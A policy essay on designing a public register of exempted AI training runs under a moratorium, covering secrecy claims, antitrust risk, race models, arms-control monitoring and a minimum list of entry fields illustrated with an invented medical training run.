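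One rule in US chemical law would have to change for AI. When the EPA bans a chemical, the law presumes that information about it is no longer protected as secret, except for uses with a special exemption from the ban. That exception may suit a manufacturer supplying a critical need. In an AI moratorium, though, the exempted runs are the ones that other states and citizens have to watch, so an exemption should weaken a company's claim to secrecy.

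### Testing a claim

The granting body should require companies to file, with their application, a separate written reason for each part of an entry they want to withhold. A reviewer cannot test a blanket request to keep "proprietary information" secret, like those in the Saudi case. A named executive should sign the reasons, and a false statement should count against the company's next application.

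A company that claims secrecy has to name the harm from disclosure and should explain which competitors could use the fact, and how. It should also confirm that the fact is not already public, which the reviewer can check. Wan and colleagues had an AI system search for disclosures by the six companies that submitted no reports. For each company, it found information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators. It did worse on data and computation, where it added almost nothing and missed up to eight indicators that the researchers found. A reviewer could use such a system for a first search but would still have to read the technical papers.

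Companies will often use contracts as an excuse for secrecy, because many developers rent their chips. The Index generally gives a company the point for a fact it withholds if the company discloses that a contract forbids its release and names the other party. A register could allow the same for minor details. It should not let a company use a contract to withhold a field that outsiders need, since a developer and its supplier could write any secrecy clause they liked.

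The entry should contain a public summary in place of whatever the reviewer agrees to withhold, and the date on which protection ends. Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a method can lose its value within a year or two. The medical developer's claims might go like this:

| Request to withhold | Harm named | Decision | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the hospitals that supplied records | Rivals could approach the same hospitals | Accept | The types of record and the number of countries |
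| Exact FLOP used | Rivals could calculate how efficient its methods are | Accept in part | The total, rounded to 3×10^24 |
| End date | Rivals could time their own launches | Refuse | The date |
| Company name | Customers might object to the project | Refuse, because embarrassment is not competitive harm | The name |

If totals are rounded, one published as 3×10^24 could be as high as 3.5×10^24, so a run limited to 3×10^24 could exceed its limit by about a sixth without the public noticing. The inspectors would have the exact figure and would have to catch the excess.

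The reviewer should not be the official who decides on the exemption, because someone who has approved a run has an interest in avoiding questions about it. Competitors' staff could advise on whether a kind of information is valuable but should not see the application. The reviewer also needs a deadline. Under the chemical law, the EPA normally gives a company 30 days' notice before publishing something against its wishes, during which the company can go to court. The medical run takes only 35 days, so the same procedure could keep a disputed fact out of the register until the run was nearly over. The granting body could avoid this by publishing the summary and the rest of the entry at the start, while the dispute over the withheld detail continues.

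A reviewer might still approve every claim, as the Minamata Convention's members did with requests for extensions. The granting body should therefore publish how many claims it receives and refuses each year, by type of information. A register with a hundred entries a year and three claims in each would produce 300 claims, few enough for a small staff to read them all. The EPA, by contrast, had thousands of filings and checked hardly any.

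### Competition law

Developers may also object that competition law forbids them to reveal their plans to one another. Lawyers at Holland & Knight examined the problem after Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing laboratories agreed to limit their training computation or the kinds of runs they carry out, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn plain agreements of this type without weighing their benefits, so a safety motive would probably not make one lawful. Amodei acknowledged the difficulty and suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

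In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this sort. An association of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the association could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

Sharing information is less serious than agreeing to limits, and American courts usually weigh its effects case by case. They worry most about information that reveals current or future plans, gives details of individual companies, or is available to competitors but not customers. Publishing the information to everyone removes the last concern. If hospitals, journalists and regulators can also read the medical developer's entry, its competitors gain no private advantage from it.

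Developers could use a register to signal their plans to one another. In the early 1990s the US Justice Department sued several large airlines over a shared system for distributing fares. The airlines had attached future start and end dates to fares and, according to the department, used them to signal price rises and see who would follow. The airlines settled and agreed to restrict the practice. Similarly, an AI company might announce a large run months ahead, wait to see whether its rivals announced one too, and withdraw its application if they did not.

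A legal duty to report protects developers from antitrust risk better than openness does. A company that files an entry because a statute requires it has not agreed to anything with its competitors, and the state has set the limit on training. If the companies ran the register under a voluntary accord, the risk would remain even if every entry were public. The granting body should therefore receive each company's application separately and keep company representatives out of discussions of one another's future runs.

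American law also has a small precedent for combining publication with confidentiality. Companies that do joint research can limit their antitrust liability under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act if they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The government then publishes a notice that names the participants and describes the planned work in general terms, and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. Holland & Knight consider the Act's protection only partial for an agreement to slow AI development.

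## What an entry tells a rival, and whether publishing calms or speeds a race

Competition lawyers worry that companies will read one another's plans and slow down together, while governments worry that a rival will read them and speed up. Both effects depend on what a reader can work out from an entry, which is often more than the entry states.

### Reading one entry

Suppose the entry for the medical run gives its total of 3×10^24 FLOP, its site, its purpose, and start and end dates 35 days apart. Dividing the total by the time gives an average of about 9.9×10^17 operations a second. If chips in large clusters reach 40 to 70 per cent of their rated speed, the developer used about 1,400 to 2,500 H100-equivalents. Rounding the total to one digit widens the range to about 1,200 to 2,900. A register that publishes the total and the dates therefore lets rivals roughly estimate the number of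 chips, even if it reserves the exact number for governments.

A rival government that also receives the exact number of chips can reverse the calculation and work out how efficiently the developer uses them. This matters because keeping thousands of chips busy is a difficult engineering problem. For example, if the 2,000 chips finished in 25 days instead of 35, they ran at about 70 per cent of their rated speed.

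A rival that knows the site can estimate what the developer could do next. Two thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts at full power. If planning documents show that the building has a 20-megawatt supply, it could run several times as many chips. The rival also knows where to point a satellite or send a spy.

The more precisely a developer states a run's purpose, the more the entry helps a rival. "Medical models" would be almost useless to a competitor, while "predicting which drug molecules damage the liver" would warn it to expect a particular product. Outsiders need something close to the second wording to judge whether the run's size fits its purpose. A foreign government would care more about the developer's ability to manage a run nearly as large as DeepSeek-R1's than about the drug research, because the same staff and chips could train a general model next.

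Rivals may already know some of what an entry reveals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that most or all leading AI companies in the United States and China already understand the field's general technical figures, such as how capability grows with computation, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. It made an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. This is the institute's judgement, not a measurement, and it concerns the industry as a whole, so a rival may understand scaling laws and still not know how many chips one developer has in one building.

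### Reading a series

A series of entries from the same developer reveals more than any one of them. Suppose the medical developer registers 10^24 FLOP in January, 3×10^24 in May and 10^25 in September. Its computation is roughly tripling every four months, so a rival can expect about 3×10^25 the following January. The rival can also see that the developer has more chips. At the old rate per chip, 2,000 chips would need about 117 days for the September run, so if the entry again allows 35 days, the developer must now have about 6,700.

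The series also suggests that the earlier runs worked, since companies seldom triple their spending on a method that failed. Together, the entries form a capability roadmap that shows which abilities a developer expects to reach and when. A reviewer who judges each confidentiality claim separately would miss this roadmap, because no single entry contains it.

A drop in the compute figure can be just as informative. If the developer's next medical model is better than the last but took only 3×10^24 FLOP, competitors learn that a roughly threefold saving is possible, so they take less risk by investing in the search for it.

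### What a gap reveals

Secrecy can give information away too. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for recent work on nuclear fission and noticed that American papers had stopped appearing. From this, he correctly concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Moscow also had reports from its spies in Britain, so the influence of his letter is uncertain.

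Flyorov could do this because physicists had previously published freely. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission in 1939 and 1940 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). If the Americans had never published on fission, he could have inferred little from their silence in 1942.

A register would create the same kind of habit. If the medical developer filed an entry every four months for two years and then stopped while its site still drew power, a rival would suspect that it had moved to classified work. A blank numbered entry in the month its next one was due would strengthen the suspicion. Similarly, if three entries in a hundred omit the purpose, foreign intelligence services will study those three.

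The granting body could avoid this by withholding the same fields from every entry. If no public entry gives an exact site, a rival learns nothing from a missing one. But the public would lose the sites of ninety-seven harmless runs to protect three sensitive ones. It would also lose some useful evidence, because a gap that alerts a rival can also alert a journalist or a neighbouring state to an approval that officials wanted to hide.

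### The case that publication speeds a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that information makes a race more dangerous. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and an upper limit, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

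A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its own enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The limit µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That point is small beside the usual differences in skill when µ is 4, but when µ is 1 it can let a reckless team beat a much more skilled one.

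Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for the choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They do so under three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ (importance of skill) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
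|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability, µ, is 2. If both teams know both capabilities, the trailing team is tempted to cut precautions and overtake. The leader cuts its own until the other has nothing to gain, which leaves its safety level equal to the gap, 0.2, and the chance of disaster at 80 per cent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75, because a team with a capability of 1.5 will probably win anyway, and the chance of disaster would be 25 per cent.

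Knowing each other's capabilities reduces risk when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, a leader that can see the gap takes full precautions, while one that cannot see it accepts a 10 per cent risk to stay ahead of a rival it imagines is closer. But averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, public information raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in distant ones.

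In the fourth row of the table, where the teams dislike each other less and skill matters less, the result reverses and public information is safer than private. So even on its own terms, the model is not a general argument for secrecy. Its safest condition is out of reach because governments and companies have at least some idea of their own abilities, which leaves a practical choice between the last two columns.

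The two-team result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by adding luck, so that a lead only improves a team's chance of winning. A number called decisiveness sets how much. A team that leads by 0.2 points wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 per cent at 6 and 98 per cent at 20. They keep the earlier model's random capabilities, choice of safety level and enmity.

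In their simulations, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a team little even against a close rival, so both quickly become more careful. But weak teams that cannot see their rival keep taking risks in the hope that the rival is weak too.

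Nobody can measure the decisiveness of a real race, and the figure of 6 comes from one simulation. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as scientists become more certain how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still shared results. By 1942, British and American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they spent far more on speed and worried less about safety.

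By that reasoning, current beliefs about AI increase the danger. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The Institute for Progress notes that by 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting full automation of AI research by 2028. It also notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. But competitors in a race act on what they believe, and a company that expects to win everything within two years will react strongly to news that a rival is close.

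Exemptions might add a danger that the basic models leave out. In an extended version, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the losing state's tests also create some of the risk, as they would if several developers trained risky models at once. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer, and the total risk rises under all three information conditions.

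Both models also leave out much of what a moratorium would change. In both, a country's capability is a single number that rivals either know or do not. But a register entry is evidence about one run, and a small medical run is weak evidence about who could build superintelligence first. The states in the models also cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that information can play a different role where agreements are possible, because each state can make its restraint depend on the other's.

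### A satellite race and a missile race

The same paper tests its reasoning on four historical cases, two of which bear directly on a register. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had been working on its own programme without much urgency. After Sputnik, it knew for certain that it was slightly behind, and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which public information worsened a race between close rivals.

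In the same month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, and it discovered that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a race driven by private information, and suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented it.

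The missile case is a better argument for checking entries than for publishing them. The Americans heard a false public claim that they could not disprove at the time. A state could likewise register enormous training runs that it could not carry out, to frighten rivals or impress investors. Publication calms a race only if inspectors confirm that the run took place at the declared size.

The other two cases are less persuasive. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same, and most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the researchers chose the cases to illustrate the model, and other explanations fit them. Most treaty members gain access to civilian nuclear technology and would face sanctions if they left, so they might stay out of a race even if they did not know how far behind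 they were.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, reaches a compatible result for moderate rivalries. In its model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### The case that publication calms

States that cannot see what a rival is doing often prepare for the worst. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how this contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that both hid weapons work and guarded him.

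Saddam had a reason unrelated to weapons for keeping inspectors out, because the United States was supporting coup plots against him and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that the weapons programmes continued, relying almost entirely on the presumption that Iraq was good at concealment.

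Iraq's fear and America's suspicion were equally reasonable, and Coe and Vaynman base a general theory of arms control on the conflict between them. In their model, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. The two states can make a deal only if monitoring reveals enough for the watching state to be confident of catching a cheat, but not so much that that state would do better to exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building more weapons itself.

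The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, the states can choose any level in between. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level works and both states keep arming, even though a deal would leave them better off. The minimum rises when cheating is quick and rewarding, and the maximum falls when the sites that inspectors must visit contain other secrets. In the model, if monitoring exposed nothing useful in a conflict, the states could always agree.

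The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the great powers agreed to limits without inspections. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers and inspectors would have had to enter the factories to check. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become.

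A training cluster of 100,000 chips is nearly as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but like an aircraft factory it can switch between permitted and forbidden work without any outward sign. Outsiders therefore need a lot of information to tell an exempted run from a banned one. How much can safely be published depends on the kind of information. A rival could do little with the fact that a run used 3×10^24 FLOP, but it could use the training code immediately.

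Negotiators can sometimes move the limits by changing how they monitor. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

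Like the sensor, an entry could leave out the exact total. A developer that fears what rivals would calculate from that total could publish only the limit and the inspectors' confirmation that it had stayed below the limit. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. They caution that this works only if both states trust the monitor to be impartial and competent.

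The evidence for the theory comes from three settings, chosen for variety, which account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. It shows that officials worried about exposing secrets, but it is harder to show that this worry, rather than domestic politics or plain hostility, stopped a particular deal. For a register, the theory is most useful as a separate test for each field of an entry.

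### Accusations and secret evidence

A state that detects a breach may stay silent to protect its source. Suppose a government learns from an agent inside the medical developer's data centre that the run is really training a general model. Publishing the accusation could expose the agent. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that international organisations can help by receiving such intelligence, analysing it and acting on it without revealing its origin.

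Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on the spread of nuclear weapons, using data on intelligence disclosures and all the known cases in which states sought such weapons. After the IAEA became better at protecting the intelligence it received, members shared more with it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall is weaker evidence than the rise in sharing, because the spread of weapons has many causes and few countries have tried to acquire them. One drawback is that states that supply intelligence gain influence over the agency, since they choose whose breaches to report.

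Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can damage the rules. Each exposed breach shows that cheating is more common than was known, so compliant states may begin to feel foolish for complying. It also increases the threat the violator poses to its neighbours. Governments that understand this publicise breaches selectively.

This is a reason to treat register entries and accusations differently. An entry records a run that the states have allowed, and publishing it does not suggest that anyone is cheating. An accusation could first go confidentially to the granting body, which would then order an inspection. As with unannounced approvals, the inspectors should not answer to the officials who approved the run.

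### Publishing the code as well

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) goes furthest in arguing for openness. It proposes that American AI companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research and publish the results. The group thinks the main difficulty is telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, because most projects do some of both and regulators know less than the companies. It therefore wants to make that judgement mostly unnecessary.

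If a company has to publish the work it does with its safety share, capability research stops being a good use of that share, because the company would pay for all the computing and its competitors would get the results free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, not decide whether each experiment improved safety.

The share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that companies could do little harm even if they used all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the share to about 25 per cent. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors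 would have complete records of the work and instructions to make sure that any capability progress became public.

If the medical developer's 2,000 chips ran all year at half their rated speed, the 5 per cent share would come to about 1.6×10^24 FLOP and the 25 per cent share to about 7.8×10^24. A single training run of either size would exceed the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. A moratorium that adopted the idea would therefore need to count safety runs against a limit as well as publish them.

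The AI Futures Project admits that openness could make the research less useful. Companies would be reluctant to use their best models and production code in published experiments, so safety researchers might work on outdated systems that fail differently from current ones. The group is unsure how best to balance openness against usefulness. It also considers an alternative in which auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using its by-products. When modelling the proposal, the group assumes that the 25 per cent share would speed up capabilities as much as a further 5 per cent of computing spent directly on them. No pilot has tested this assumption.

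The argument is stronger for rival companies than for rival states. Publication reduces the reward for hidden capability research by giving a company's private advantage to everyone, but that includes governments outside the moratorium and anyone training models in secret. If a published experiment showed how to reach the same capability with half the computation, a hidden run could be twice as effective, and the agreed FLOP limit would permit more capability than intended.

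The proposal also assumes a US slowdown, whose rules would differ from those of a moratorium. For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project thinks much wider openness may be worthwhile. Elsewhere it has recommended making all AI research public, arguing that this would make verification easier and discourage capability research. A state that feared hidden violators would have reason to prefer disclosing research to auditors instead.

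The rule would suit an exemption for safety research but fit the medical run badly, because its developer wants to sell the model and publishing the code would give competitors most of what the developer had paid for. For commercial runs, a register would have to rely on inspectors to look for capability work.

### A parallel from drug development

Drug companies already read one another's registered trials, which show what disease a company is targeting, with what kind of drug and roughly when it expects results. That could prompt a competitor to hurry. It could also lead one to give up, since a rival's failed trial suggests that similar drugs may fail too, and a rival far ahead may leave too little of the market to justify continuing.

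A register could both slow and speed up AI developers. If the medical developer's entry showed that it had abandoned its run at 10^24 FLOP, others planning the same kind of model would reconsider. But two states racing for a decisive military advantage have more reason than drug companies to speed up when a rival succeeds, and less reason to stop when it fails. Drug companies compete for separate markets under patents that protect the loser's other products, and a failed drug does not usually endanger people who never took it.

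### When each effect is likely

Whether publishing calms or speeds a race depends most on how close the competitors are. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped. These gaps are narrow, and the two governments distrust each other. In both race models, public information is most dangerous when the gap is narrow, at least if the leading developer can expect to win decisively. Detailed entries for exempted runs near the frontier could therefore do real harm, particularly if they gave exact totals and showed each developer's next step.

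A moratorium should reduce the number of such entries, because it bans most frontier runs. Many of the remaining exemptions would be for models like the medical one, whose training run is far smaller than the leading companies' and would reveal little about who would win a race. The missile and Iraq cases are the better guide to these exemptions, and a rival would have more cause for alarm if it saw no entry than if it saw one.

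The main exception is a moratorium that states expect to end. The AI Futures Project warns that the computing left idle by an international agreement could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Exempted runs would keep staff practised and chips running, and a rival could use the entries to estimate who would be ready to restart first. Even entries for small medical runs could then look like preparation for a restart. Confirmation by inspectors that each run kept to its purpose would help, as would a limit on how much exempted computing any one state could have.

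Publication is most likely to calm rivals when inspectors have confirmed the figures, the runs are well short of the frontier, and the published fields reveal little that a competitor could copy. It is most likely to speed up a race when close rivals can read one another's plans for large general models, or when a government can exaggerate its runs without anyone checking.

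## Choosing what every public entry must contain

Outsiders can notice an abuse only if the entry contains the fact that would reveal it, but each added fact also gives rivals more information. If negotiators let every state choose its own fields, they would probably get a register like the Stockholm Convention's, where "Not provided" fills the quantity column for PFOS. They need one short list of required fields for all states. Clinical-trial registries have had such a list for about twenty years, and it is a good starting point.

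### Starting from the list for clinical trials

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets standards for other trial registers but does not keep one itself. *How will the platform work?* described this role when the scheme was still a plan, and said that researchers would have to publicly disclose 20 facts about a trial before recruiting anyone. WHO has since replaced that version with its Trial Registration Data Set 1.3.1, which has 24 items. A trial counts as fully registered only when all of them appear in the register.

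An exemption register could copy that rule directly by giving an exemption no legal force until its entry is complete. A developer with 2,000 chips waiting would then have a strong reason to fill in every field. Most of the items also have a counterpart in a training run:

| WHO items | Counterpart for a training run | In the minimum list? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial number, registration date, other identifying numbers | Entry number and date, numbers of related runs | Yes |
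| Funders, primary and secondary sponsors | Developer, partners, supplier of the computing | Developer only |
| Contacts for public and scientific queries | An office that answers questions about the run | Yes, with the developer's name |
| Public and scientific titles | Purpose in plain language, technical title | Plain language only |
| Countries of recruitment | Country where the chips are | Yes, as the responsible state |
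| Health condition, intervention | Field of use, training method | Field of use only |
| Criteria for including and excluding participants | Kinds of data the run may and may not use | Excluded kinds only |
| Study type | Training from scratch or post-training | Yes, with the purpose |
| Dates of first enrolment and completion | Start and end dates | Yes |
| Sample size, planned and actual | FLOP allowed and FLOP used | Yes |
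| Recruitment status | Planned, running, suspended, finished | Yes |
| Primary and secondary outcomes | Tests the finished model should pass | Main test only |
| Ethics review | Approval, its date and its legal ground | Yes |
| Summary results | Result of the tests, inspectors' finding | Yes, briefly |
| Plan to share participants' data | Who may examine the finished model | No |

Sample size is the closest match. WHO asks how many participants the researchers planned to enrol and how many they did enrol, the comparison that counted against Japan in the whaling case. WHO's definition of a primary outcome also includes the outcome that researchers used to calculate their sample size. An AI developer would similarly name the test that justifies the size of its run. If the medical developer says it needs 3×10^24 FLOP to predict liver damage reliably, the test should measure how reliably the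 model predicts liver damage, not its general medical knowledge.

The identifying numbers would help guard against developers splitting one run into several. SPIRIT, a guideline for writing trial protocols, reproduces the registry entry for a trial by Germany's Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine. The entry gives the trial's number at ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, and four others, including two from other registries, so readers can recognise the trial wherever it appears. An AI developer would similarly list its earlier runs for the same project and the entry for any exempted model that it starts from. A developer that split the medical run into four would then have to make a false statement in at least three entries to hide the split, whereas under the MIRI draft it could have said nothing.

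ClinicalTrials.gov also assigns the trial number and registration date automatically instead of letting researchers enter them, according to its cross-reference *WHO/ICMJE*. A register that does this makes it harder for an official to backdate an approval or skip a number in the sequence.

Public entries should leave out training methods. For clinical trials, WHO asks for enough detail about the treatment to distinguish the groups of participants, such as the dose and duration. The equivalent for a model would be its training recipe, which is what competitors most want. WHO lets companies use a chemical name or code for a new drug that has no generic name yet, and a developer could likewise use a code name for an unreleased model.

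WHO's 20-item list had no fields for ethics review, completion date, results or data sharing, which WHO later added. Trials were therefore easier to find than to follow up. An AI register can avoid this problem by including an outcome field from the first day. WHO's current list still has no fields for an expiry date or conditions. Exempted AI runs, unlike most trials, take place under an exception to a ban, so the AI list has to add both.

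### Nine fields and what each one costs

The minimum list below has nine fields. Its second column draws on the abuses a register has to expose, and the last column gives a coarser form that a reviewer could accept if a company proved its claim to secrecy:

| Field | Abuse it helps to expose | What it could give away | Coarser form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number, with related runs | Unannounced approval, splitting | How often the developer trains | Number alone, for classified runs |
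| Holder and responsible state | Favouritism | That the company works in this field | State and type of organisation |
| Permitted purpose | False or drifting purpose | A coming product | Field of use, with excluded data |
| Legal ground | Favouritism, approval by default | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Compute ceiling | Oversized run | Efficiency, size of the cluster | One significant figure |
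| Start and end dates | Overrun, splitting | Timing of a launch | Calendar week |
| Expiry | Renewal out of habit | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Oversight conditions | Run that outgrows its permit | Capacity of the site, gaps in monitoring | Kinds of check, without their dates |
| Status and outcome | Drifting purpose, needless renewal | Whether the method worked | Finished or stopped, and whether it kept to its terms |

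One field should name both the holder and the state, because the company must keep to the ceiling and the state must explain why it put the company forward. If the developer belongs to one country and rents chips in another, the entry should name both countries and mark the one that applied. A reviewer should allow an entry to give the type of organisation instead of a name only for military runs. The type alone would have been useless for checking the Saudi nuclear approvals, where every applicant was an American company.

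In an entry's statement of purpose, the limits on training data matter nearly as much as the description. A developer registered for "medical models" could add computer code to the training data without contradicting its entry. The wording "Drug safety, with no computer code beyond 1 per cent of the data" is still vague about the product, but an inspector can check the data against it, and an employee who sees more code than that being added knows that something is wrong.

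The MIRI draft allows a run to be exempted after an individual assessment, under a general vote or because a deadline ran out. Naming the legal ground in the entry shows readers which of these happened and does the developer no harm. If half of one state's exempted runs were approved because a deadline ran out, other governments would want to know why the agency was so slow.

The compute field should show the amount requested next to the amount allowed, as under the Montreal Protocol. It should also give the reason for the size in a sentence or two. WHO's experience with results suggests including a blank for the amount used, to be filled in by the inspectors.

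The end date is the developer's forecast of when training will finish, and the expiry date is the last day on which the permission allows any training. The gap between them leaves time for breakdowns, but the developer can also use a long gap for more training.

The list omits several facts that researchers would like, including those that the three-tier division reserves for governments and inspectors. The cost of the run and the supplier's name would interest competition authorities but expose few of the abuses in the table. Each added field also brings more confidentiality claims, and a small staff can handle three claims per entry more easily than ten.

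If negotiators had to shorten the list, they should cut purpose and compute last. With both, anyone can ask whether a run's size fits its stated purpose, the question that decided the whaling case.

### Why the size of the site matters

A reader can estimate from the ceiling and the dates that the medical run needs about 2,000 chips, but cannot tell how many the site has. If it has 10,000, it could perform about 1.5×10^25 FLOP in the same 35 days, five times the ceiling. The developer could finish the medical run in a week and use the chips for something else for the other four weeks, and nothing in the public entry would reveal it.

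The gap before the expiry date adds to the problem. Suppose the permission lasts 56 days, to leave three weeks for breakdowns:

| Chips at the site | Possible in 35 days | Possible in 56 days | Multiple of the ceiling by expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0×10^24 FLOP | 4.8×10^24 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 7.5×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1.5×10^25 | 2.4×10^25 | 8 |

At the largest site, each spare week is enough for a second medical run. The ceiling and the dates therefore limit abuse only if somebody knows the site's capacity and can check what the remaining chips are being used for. Governments and inspectors would know the capacity, but the public entry should at least show that they have checked.

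The last column offers a way to do that, since a register could publish the multiple without the number of chips. An exact multiple would reveal that number, however, because a reader who knows that the site could perform 1.6 times 3×10^24 FLOP in 56 days can calculate that it has 2,000 chips. A band such as "less than twice the ceiling" works better. It implies that the site has fewer than about 2,500 chips, which is also the top of the range a reader could already estimate from the ceiling and the dates.

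A high multiple would not prove bad faith. The medical developer might rent 2,000 of the 10,000 chips in a building it shares with a bank and a film studio. The inspectors would have to account for the other 8,000, and the entry could then show "more than five times" with a statement that they had done so.

The multiple also depends on the assumed speed. At 70 per cent of their rated speed, 2,000 chips could reach about 2.2 times the ceiling by expiry, so the band in the entry would be wrong. Any standard speed that states agree on should therefore be near the top of the realistic range. The examples here assume 50 per cent.

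### The medical run, filled in twice

The next table shows a complete entry for the medical run in two versions. The dates, names and test are as invented as the run. In the second version the developer has persuaded the reviewer to accept bands wherever a figure could help a competitor:

| Field | Exact figures | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 46; no related runs; trained from scratch | 46; no related runs; trained from scratch |
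| Holder and state | Developer A, State B | Developer A, State B |
| Purpose | Predicting which drug molecules damage the liver; no more than 1 per cent computer code | Drug safety; no more than 1 per cent computer code |
| Legal ground | General vote on medical technology; this run assessed and approved on 18 February 2030 | The same |
| Compute ceiling | Requested 4×10^24 FLOP, allowed 3×10^24; reason: smaller trial models missed rare injuries | 2×10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP; the same reason |
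| Start and end | 1 March to 4 April 2030 | March to April 2030 |
| Expiry | 25 April 2030 | End of April 2030 |
| Oversight conditions | Site can reach 1.6 times the ceiling by expiry; inspectors read chip records weekly and test the model on days 14 and 35 | Site can reach less than twice the ceiling; inspectors check chip records and the model |
| Status and outcome | Finished on 4 April; used 2.9×10^24 FLOP; kept to its terms; met its target on the liver test | Finished; kept to its terms |

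The second entry is still mostly as useful as the first. It gives readers a name to ask about, a legal ground, a stated purpose they can test against the list of excluded data, and the inspectors' finding. Publishing it does Developer A little harm, and nobody can work out from it how many chips the developer has.

But readers can work out little else from the banded version either. The exact version implies between 1,400 and 2,500 chips. In the banded version, the run could have started on the last day of March and ended on the first of April, or lasted all 61 days of the two months. With a ceiling anywhere between 2×10^24 and 5×10^24, it could have used between about 550 and 73,000 chips. A newspaper that learned the site had 10,000 chips could not tell whether that was suspicious.

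Most of the uncertainty comes from the dates. If the register listed exact days and kept the band for compute, the range would shrink to between about 950 and 4,200 chips. Exact days would also make split runs easier to spot, because with only months listed, four nine-day runs in successive weeks would all be marked "March to April". A company worried about its launch could ask to list calendar weeks instead, which blur the duration by only a few days.

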